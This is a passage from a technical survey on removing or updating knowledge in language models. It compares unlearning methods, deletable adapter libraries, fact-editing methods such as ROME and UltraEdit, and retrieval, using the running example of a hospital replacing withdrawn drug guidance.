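Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on 7-billion-parameter models. Most reduced both word-for-word copying and knowledge of the content, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the best at removing content, as was a method that trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change. Both sharply reduced the model's usefulness and worked poorly on large forget sets and repeated requests. Retraining an adapter without the withdrawn articles avoids the privacy problem in principle, because the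 result is the retrained adapter that MUSE uses as its standard.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model can pass these tests and still hold the knowledge in a form that a little training restores. That happened in two experiments described earlier, one with MaxEnt and one with the Harry Potter books.

Relearning tests can mislead because the model may learn the facts again from the new text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and testing on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the model those facts, so they must still have been in its weights.

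Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory, could restore unlearned knowledge without any training. Suppose a weight is 0.0512 before unlearning and 0.0489 afterwards, and the quantised model stores weights in steps of 0.01. Both values round to 0.05, so quantisation cancels the change. This is most likely with unlearning methods that make small changes to protect the rest of the model. A hospital that removes a topic by unlearning and then quantises the model to fit its own computers should therefore test the quantised version.

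Deleting an adapter doesn't carry these risks for knowledge that only the adapter held. No weights remain for rounding or further training to restore.

### LACUNA: do the methods change the right weights?

If knowledge comes back after unlearning, the method may have changed the wrong weights. Researchers couldn't check this directly, because nobody knows which weights in an ordinary model hold a given fact. Boglioni and colleagues solved this by choosing in advance which weights would hold the facts.

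They divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on general text mixed with these details. A group's details could update only that group's weights, while general text could update all the weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models didn't memorise enough of the details.

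The people to forget came from three groups, and the people to retain came from the other three. After applying each unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues measured how well its weight changes targeted the weights assigned to the forget groups. A score of 0.5 means the changes were no better targeted than chance, and 1 means perfect targeting.

They compared SimNPO with two methods that try to locate knowledge before changing it. AlphaEdit edits facts, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the forget and retain sets differ. They also included OracleGrad, which does gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, but changes only the correct weights, which the researchers specify. The table gives results for the smaller model when the details to forget were email addresses and the details to retain were of a different kind. The first two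 columns show the share of tokens in the correct answers that the model still got right.

| Method | People to forget | People to retain | Change on easy science questions | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 points | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −6 points | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −18 points | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | +2 points | 0.915 |

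Of the three practical methods, SimNPO caused the most forgetting, but it spread its changes almost evenly between the weights it should have changed and those it shouldn't have. The model's score on easy science questions fell by 18 points, and by 36 when SimNPO removed phone numbers. The science scores probably come from a small sample, since every change is a multiple of two points, but losses this large are unlikely to be noise.

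Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on other people's details and counted how many forgotten email addresses came back. A large share returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after OracleGrad. This supports the idea that precise changes erase knowledge more thoroughly, but precision doesn't fully explain the results. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO prevented recovery as well as OracleGrad did, even though its targeting score was only about 0.52.

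OracleGrad can't be used on an ordinary model, because it requires knowing where the facts are stored. With an adapter library, that location is known for everything the adapters were trained on. Boglioni and colleagues similarly suggest that, when training involves sensitive data, it may be better to confine what the model memorises to particular weights or modules from the start.

### Adapters that suppress knowledge

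A developer can also keep the base model unchanged and train an adapter to do the unlearning. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) trained LoRA adapters this way on TOFU, and replaced gradient ascent with a different loss function because ascent significantly reduced the model's utility.

An unlearning adapter suppresses knowledge that the base model still has, so detaching it brings the knowledge back. Detaching a library's adapter takes the knowledge away, because the base model lacks it. The hospital would therefore have to keep an unlearning adapter attached and guard the base model. With a library, it would erase the adapter and could share the base model freely.

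Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, use such adapters for requests that arrive one after another. They test models that accept both images and text on 127 well-known people, films, animals and other subjects. Each method unlearns the subjects in four batches, one at a time. In their own method, LUMoE, each batch gets a LoRA adapter that teaches the model to refuse questions about its subjects. A separate commercial model extracts the subject's name from every question and checks it against the lists of removed subjects. If the name is on a list, the system loads that batch's adapter. Otherwise, the original model answers.

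The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the first batch on LLaVA-7B, right after its removal and again after all four removals.

| Method | Forgetting, after one | Utility, after one | Forgetting, after four | Utility, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LUMoE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The utility scores show that repeated unlearning ruined the models. The forgetting scores are less informative because Li and colleagues award points for clear refusals, so a model that has lost the facts but writes gibberish scores zero. This measure favours LUMoE, which trains its adapters to refuse, unlike the other methods in the table.

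LUMoE's stable results come from the routing. When Li and colleagues trained the same refusals into one model without the router, utility on the first batch fell from 0.51 to 0.27 over the four removals, because the model began refusing questions it should have answered. The router also needs to be very accurate. A smaller router, which averaged 97.1% accuracy, lowered utility on the second batch from 0.88 to 0.64.

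Each adapter took about 11 minutes to train and 170 megabytes to store, and checking a question took about two seconds. But if the router already detects questions about a withdrawn drug, the hospital could skip the adapter and return a fixed refusal. With either method, the base model still contains information about the drug. The hospital would also have to run the router itself or send its pharmacists' questions to an outside company.

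### Limiting the damage with a null space

Wang and colleagues' method, UUE, is meant to work without a router. It places an adapter after the feed-forward part of several middle layers, where it changes each activation $h$ to $(I + \Delta U)\,h$. The aim is to change activations on the forget set while leaving those on the retain set almost as they were:

$$\Delta U\,H_R \approx 0$$

The columns of $H_R$ are the activations on retained text. Directions in which these activations are close to zero form an approximate *null space*, and UUE lets the adapter respond only to those directions. OSRM, described earlier, chooses the starting directions of new adapters in a similar way.

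Suppose retained questions produce the activation $(1, 0)$. To leave them unaffected, the adapter may respond only to the second number. If questions about the withdrawn drug produce $(0.6, 0.8)$, the adapter receives a signal of 0.8 and can change the answer. If they produce $(0.99, 0.14)$, the signal is only 0.14, which gives the adapter little input to act on. With a signal of zero, it couldn't change the activation at all. A withdrawn anticoagulant would probably have this problem, because questions about it resemble questions about warfarin.

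Within the permitted directions, UUE works in three steps:

1. For each forget-set example, the program finds a change to the activation that makes the original answer more likely.
2. It takes the negative of the resulting activation as the target, which points the model away from that answer without specifying a replacement.
3. It calculates the adapter that brings the forget-set activations closest to their targets. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the adapter itself needs no gradual training.

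On TOFU with 5% of the authors removed, the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the original ones fell from 0.97 to 0.48, compared with 0.40 for the retrained model. Utility fell from 0.63 to 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the retrained model. Forget quality was only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, which means the statistical test still easily distinguished the model from the retrained one. UUE had the best forget quality of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, but it exceeded 0.05 in only one of four settings, with the smaller model and 1% of the authors.

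Removing the adapter restores the original computation exactly. Wang and colleagues present this easy removal as an advantage, and it does help a hospital that wants to test a removal before committing to it. It would be a drawback for a publisher that wants its articles out of the weights, because the original model can be restored.

### When unlearning only moves the router

In mixture-of-experts models, unlearning can also appear successful without removing the knowledge. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that the router sends most tokens from text on a narrow subject to a few experts, about six to nine of the 64 in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. During unlearning, the router increasingly sends forget-set questions to other experts. The model's answers get worse, as the training objective requires, but the experts that hold the knowledge are no longer used and stop receiving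 updates. Unlearning then damages experts unrelated to the topic.

Freezing the router's weights doesn't prevent this, because changes in earlier layers still alter the router's inputs. SEUF instead finds the one expert most involved with the topic, updates only that expert and its router (0.06% of the model's parameters), and adds a penalty that keeps the router selecting that expert. With gradient ascent on Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 30% with or without SEUF. MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 33.9% without SEUF and to 50.1% with it.

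Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that a topic's knowledge sits in several experts, so updating one leaves the knowledge in the others intact. They also think a penalty is too weak to stop the router from drifting. GRIP lets every expert change but restricts the router's updates so that the same experts keep handling the retained text. It approximates this restriction on small batches. One version applies the restriction throughout unlearning, which takes 1.71 times as long as unlearning alone. Another corrects the router once at the end and takes 1.21 times as long.

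Zhu and colleagues tested whether knowledge remained in experts that the router had stopped using. They made each unlearned model use the experts it had selected before unlearning, then repeated the WMDP questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with the original experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 26% | 37% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% |
| GRIP | 24% | 27% |

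All three models showed equally little knowledge of the removed topic in normal use, but only the GRIP model's accuracy stayed close to chance when it used the original experts. With RMU as the unlearning method, GRIP also kept accuracy on retained subjects higher, at 65%, compared with 58% for SEUF and 35% with neither. These results don't prove that GRIP erased everything, because Zhu and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and knowledge that this test didn't detect might still return after fine-tuning.

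Ordinary unlearning left the knowledge in these models and only suppressed its use, much as if the hospital kept a publisher's adapter on disk and set the router to skip it. The hospital can delete the adapter instead, because it knows which file to erase.

### Unlearning a library's base model

The hospital might combine the two approaches by deleting a withdrawn drug's adapter and then unlearning what the base model knows about the drug. This would affect the other adapters, because unlearning changes the base model's activations, as switching to a new version of the base model does, and RMU is designed to change them. The hospital would have to retest every adapter and probably retrain some. It could avoid this by loading an unlearning adapter only for questions about the withdrawn drug, but then the drug's removal would depend on the router selecting that adapter.

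The table compares the three approaches. The first two columns assume that no other adapter was trained on the withdrawn documents.

| | Deleting an adapter | Deleting an adapter on a filtered base | Post-hoc unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Group the documents and train separate adapters | The same, plus pretraining a base without the topic | None before training, but it needs a forget set and usually a retain set |
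| Reach into pretraining knowledge | None | Covers the filtered topic, except what the filter missed or the model can infer | Can suppress any topic, with no guarantee of removal |
| Cost per request | Erasing a file or retraining one adapter | The same | Further training, then retesting the whole model |
| Collateral damage | None to other adapters | The same | Often large, and worse after repeated requests |
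| Relearning | Nothing left in the adapter, but the base keeps what it knew | Slow: compute ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.56 in Roland and colleagues' tests | Often fast: from 0.46 to 0.91 for MaxEnt in the same tests |
| Granularity | One adapter, or one document with retraining | The same for adapters, but the base lacks only topics chosen before pretraining | Any chosen text or topic, though related knowledge may suffer |

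## How does a library compare with editing single facts or looking text up?

Deleting or retraining an adapter changes everything the adapter holds. If the hospital's assistant gives one wrong dose, the hospital may prefer to correct that dose and leave the rest of the drug guidance alone. Model editing does this by changing the weights that produce the wrong answer. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged. The hospital keeps its documents in a searchable index, and the system copies the relevant passages into the prompt when a pharmacist asks a question.

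### Editing one fact with ROME

Before changing a fact, an editor needs to know which weights to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by running it three times on each sentence:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The program records every activation.
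2. The program adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but restores one of the recorded activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

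Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix $W$ of one of these feed-forward parts as a store of keys and values. A key $k$ is the activation that a subject's name produces, and $Wk$ is the information the matrix returns about that subject. To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, ROME finds the matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and changes the values of the other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

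$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys already in use, and the program estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. It gets $k_*$ by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the activations. It then searches for a $v_*$ that makes the new answer likely without changing the model's general description of the subject.

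Suppose the hospital wants to replace the old warfarin dose. Let the warfarin key be $k_* = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, because most other drugs' keys point mainly along the first number. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.15, 0.8)$, and the denominator is $0.15 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.73$. For any key $(a, b)$, the edit adds this fraction of the difference between the new value and the old one:

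$$\frac{0.15\,a + 0.8\,b}{0.73}$$

For warfarin the fraction is 1, so the model gets the new value in full. For ibuprofen, whose key is $(1, 0)$, the fraction is 0.21. Without $C$ it would be 0.6, the same crosstalk as in the earlier example of two overlapping adapters. ROME reduces crosstalk by keeping the change away from directions that other facts use.

A ROME edit adds one column times one row to a single matrix, so it is in effect a rank-1 adapter. In the simple model that Chen and colleagues used to study two-hop questions, the smallest rank-1 LoRA update that corrects one fact closely resembles ROME's update. The hospital could therefore save an edit as a small file and subtract it later.

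Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to edit false statements from the CounterFact dataset into a model, one at a time. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the true one in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

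One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. This claim fits the edit, but neither the edit nor history supports it. A model with an edited dose might likewise make up a reason for the change. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so an edit that places a landmark in Seattle doesn't teach the model to name that landmark when asked what is in Seattle.

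### From one edit to two million

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT changes many facts in one calculation. But facts keep changing, so an editing method also has to work on a model it has already edited. Older methods often ruin the model after enough rounds of editing. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. The table gives percentage scores on ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions.

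| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 26.3 | 6.02 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 | 0.07 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 48.2 | 0.10 |

AlphaEdit did well here but scored zero on all four sets of questions with another model, Mistral-7B.

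Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, introduced the faster of the two methods that held up. For each fact, the program records the activation entering a weight matrix and the gradient that shows how the matrix's output should change. It rescales both with running averages over all the edits so far, then solves for one weight change $\Delta$ that serves the whole batch:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|H\Delta - V\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

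The rows of $H$ are the activations, and the rows of $V$ are the desired output changes, which the program calculates from the rescaled gradients. The second term keeps the weight change small. StableEdit, Ma and colleagues' own method, adds some practice edits at the start so that the averages are reliable sooner, and corrects for correlations between the gradients' numbers. Without the rescaling, StableEdit scored 39.1% on edited questions with Mistral-7B, the same as before any editing, compared with 78.9% for the full method.

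These methods can handle far more edits than a hospital would need. After 2 million edits with UltraEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 83.5% on the edited questions and 79.1% on paraphrases. After 500,000 edits taken from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, StableEdit scored 72.4% and 66.9%. The method in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) stayed stable for 10,000 edits. The broader language tests cover fewer edits. Gu and colleagues found almost no loss after 20,000, and Ma and colleagues found little loss after 30,000.

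The scores for unrelated questions are harder to interpret. With StableEdit, they rose from 38.9% to 48.2% on ZsRE and from 27.2% to 69.1% on a larger set. Editing shouldn't teach a model facts that aren't in the edits, so the model probably learned the form of answer that the test expects. Such a gain could hide the loss of some facts the model knew before.

The usual tests can also make editing look more successful than it is. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them feed the model the correct answer as it writes. Suppose the right answer is "40 milligrams daily" and the model begins with "60". The test records one error, replaces "60" with "40", and has the model predict the next word. The model then gets "milligrams" and "daily" right and scores two out of three, even though the dose it gave was wrong. These tests also cut the output off at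 the length of the right answer, which hides any errors the model would have made after that point.

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with the model writing complete answers and another model judging them. The table shows the results of single edits to Llama-3-8B on questions it had got wrong.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
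| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 10.3% |

After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods succeeded only about 10% of the time on average. These results predate UltraEdit and StableEdit, so they don't show how those would do. Gu and colleagues used a model as judge on ZsRE, where UltraEdit still beat its rivals, but the cost kept them from using one on their larger tests.

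### Edits kept outside the original weights

WISE and GRACE, the two methods that did worst in the realistic test, leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in an added memory. When a question arrives, the system checks whether it matches a stored edit and, if so, uses the memory to change the answer. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) places such a memory around one feed-forward layer. Each entry has a key and a value, and the system compares the direction of the question's activation with the keys. It then moves the activation toward the nearest stored pattern in small steps, so that different wordings of a question reach the same entry. HoReN's overall score on ZsRE stayed above 0.93 through 50,000 edits.

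Like an adapter library, an added memory depends on a router, so it can fail when the router makes the wrong choice. Putting task instructions in front of the question lowered GRACE's score from 0.998 to 0.412, even with the lenient scoring, probably because the instructions changed the activation so much that it no longer matched the key. In the realistic test, models edited with WISE or GRACE also often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

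ELDER, which Li, Wang and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to an adapter library because it keeps its edits in a mixture of LoRA adapters. The main difference is that an editor stores individual facts that someone has written out, while a library's adapter learns from whole documents. If an editor kept one memory entry per fact, the hospital could undo a correction by deleting its entry, but if several edits shared an adapter, the hospital would have to retrain that adapter on the edits it wanted to keep.

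Edits to the original weights are harder to undo exactly. UltraEdit and StableEdit calculate each change from weights that earlier edits have altered, and their running averages include every earlier fact. If the hospital subtracted an old edit, the later ones would still reflect it. For the same reason, a developer can't subtract one document's updates after ordinary training.

### Why a topic is not a list of facts

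To replace a topic by editing, the hospital would have to write each fact in the topic as a question with a short answer. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, automated this for Wikidata and produced 506,035 question-answer pairs from five months of changes. To avoid ambiguity, they left out questions with more than one right answer and names of more than about five words. These rules would exclude much of a drug guide. For example, warfarin interacts with many drugs, and a dose may depend on a patient's age, weight and kidney function.

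Each fact also has consequences that the list may not include. Thede and colleagues tested this with pairs of edited facts, such as "the podcast is named after the iPod" and "the iPod is made by Apple". They asked which company makes the product that the podcast is named after. With StableEdit, Mistral-7B answered 78.9% of the edited questions correctly but only 37.2% of these two-hop questions. The version without rescaling, whose edits had almost no effect, scored 29.9% on the two-hop questions. Rescaling doubled the score on the edited facts but added only about seven points on their consequences. Adapters have similar trouble combining facts, so this result doesn't favor a library, but it is a reason to test both methods on consequences.

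Removing a topic by editing is harder still, because the hospital would need a replacement answer or a refusal for every fact. If it edited 500 facts about a withdrawn drug, the model could still give out others that the hospital had missed. Deleting an adapter removes everything stored only in that adapter, including facts nobody thought to list.

### One fact may use different weights in different tasks

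Even a single fact may not be stored in a single place. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked models about the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and true-or-false. If a model used one stored copy of a fact for every format, it should be able to learn the fact in one format and use it in any other format it had mastered.

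One study tested whether facts a model gets right in one question format carry over to others, following 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the finished model. In 47.9% of testable cases, the model got a fact right in one format but not in another by the time it should have. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%. Facts that a model first got right in open questions or fill-in-the-blank questions usually carried over to other formats, but those it first got right in multiple choice often didn't. A model can choose the right option with only partial knowledge, which may explain some of these failures.

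Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads whose removal would make the model fail on that fact in that format but change little else. They found such sets in all four models they examined. For facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy by 29% to 89% in its own format and by no more than 8% in other formats or on other facts.

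The search rewarded sets of weights that affected only one format, so it shows that such sets exist, but not that they contain everything the model knows about the fact. The facts were also well known and simple. Still, the result gives one reason an edit might correct the answer to "What is the maximum dose of warfarin?" but leave the model agreeing that the old maximum is safe. Step-by-step reasoning could also bring back the old answer. When the researchers removed the weights for one format in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell by between 20% and 72% for direct answers, but only by between 12% and 30% when the model reasoned first, apparently because reasoning drew on the weights for other formats.

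Elhelo and colleagues' result matters for both editors and adapters, although they tested neither. An adapter trained only on question-answer pairs may also fail in other formats, which is another reason to include summaries and rewrites in its training text. However, the hospital doesn't need to know which of an adapter's weights serve which format when it deletes the adapter, because it erases them all.

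### When editing is the better choice

For a few known corrections, editing is faster and more precise than retraining an adapter. StableEdit takes about a tenth of a second per edit, while training an adapter can take from half a minute to several hours. An editor needs only the question and the right answer, so it works even when the hospital no longer has the original documents. Pletenev and colleagues also found that training an adapter on only a few facts can damage the model's knowledge of many others.

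If the hospital discovers a wrong dose on a Friday evening, it could edit the dose immediately and retrain the drug guidance adapter the following week. It should calculate the edit with that adapter loaded, save it as a separate file, and load the two together. Editing the shared base model instead would slightly change the activations that every other adapter receives. Before pharmacists rely on the correction, the hospital should test the model with questions about the dose in several formats and about similar drugs.

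### Looking the text up

Retrieval-augmented generation, the usual form of retrieval, finds passages the same way an embedding router finds an adapter. If the hospital wants to remove a document, it deletes the document's passages and their embeddings, and later questions can't retrieve them. The hospital doesn't have to retrain anything, because the document never affected any weights. Replacing last year's drug guidance is just as quick.

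Deleting text from an index has the same limit as deleting an adapter, since the base model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining. What it learned can also conflict with a retrieved passage, for example if it learned last year's dose. But the pharmacist can check the dose in the passage, whereas an adapter's answer comes without a source.

In tests on real Wikidata changes, Thede and colleagues found that both retrieval and continued LoRA fine-tuning with merging could outperform the editors they tried, though retrieval took more computation per answer. The comparison didn't include UltraEdit, which appeared two months later.

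Back and colleagues compared retrieval with adapters on long documents, using 40 from NarrativeQA with 10,000 to 20,000 tokens each and 115 articles from QuALITY. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B with either one adapter for the whole document or a merge of the three best-matching chunk adapters, as in the earlier routing tests.

| Method | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.08 | 32.01 |
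| One adapter | 27.05 | 42.42 |
| Three merged adapters | 22.42 | 42.42 |
| Retrieval | 29.20 | 63.79 |
| Full text in the prompt | 33.81 | 70.20 |
| Three merged adapters and retrieval | 35.55 | 60.34 |
| Three merged adapters and full text | 38.78 | 69.22 |

On NarrativeQA, one adapter gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the full text gave, and retrieval gave 78%. On QuALITY, the adapter gave only 27% and retrieval gave 83%. The difference may come from the scoring, because an adapter can gain points on NarrativeQA by learning to phrase answers in the expected way, which doesn't help on QuALITY's multiple-choice questions.

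Combining adapters with text gave the best NarrativeQA score, but on QuALITY it did slightly worse than the text alone. With the other three models, though, adding merged adapters to the full text raised the QuALITY score, for example from 72.89 to 76.26 on Qwen3-8B. Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best alongside retrieved or complete text, not as a substitute for it.

Putting the full text in the prompt became less attractive for documents over 100,000 tokens. On 20 such documents, Qwen3-8B scored 30.89 with the full text and 32.80 with retrieval. It scored 24.37 with one adapter and 34.92 with three merged adapters plus the full text.

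### How much time an adapter saves

An adapter can save time because the model doesn't have to reread the document for every question. Back and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on 30 questions about one NarrativeQA document. Putting the full text in the prompt was by far the slowest method. Merged adapters took less time in total if all the document's adapters were already in GPU memory. Loading them from disk for each question was considerably slower.

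The timing left out the training of the adapters. If training takes $T$ seconds, and answering takes $t_{\text{text}}$ seconds with the text and $t_{\text{adapter}}$ seconds without it, the adapter saves time overall only after

$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{text}} - t_{\text{adapter}}}$$

questions. An adapter that takes ten minutes to train and saves one second per question needs 600 questions to break even. The saving is smaller compared with retrieval, which adds only a few passages to the prompt. It also shrinks if the server keeps the processed document in memory between questions, as much current serving software can.

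### Which method suits which request

If one fact is wrong, the hospital should first find the source of the error. If the error is in an indexed document, correcting the passage is enough. If the model itself is wrong, editing that fact in the model is the quickest repair, and the correction should also go into the adapter's training text so that the next version includes it.

A topic that changes as a whole, such as the drug guidance, is better suited to retrieval, because pharmacists need the exact dose and the hospital can replace the index in minutes. An adapter trained on the complete new edition could help the model interpret the retrieved passages. The hospital would have to remove the old adapter at the same time, because it might bias the assistant towards the old dose even when the prompt contains the new one.

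When a publisher withdraws its articles, the hospital should delete them from the index and delete any adapter trained on them. Editing single facts is unsuitable because nobody has a list of everything the articles taught the model. If the hospital expects many withdrawals, it can keep articles with short-term licenses only in the index, so it doesn't have to retrain shared adapters.

Adapters make most sense for a large collection that rarely changes and that pharmacists consult all day, such as standard pharmacology textbooks. Such frequent use justifies the effort of training, which the hospital seldom has to repeat. Even then, the hospital should keep the textbooks in the index for questions that depend on an exact figure.
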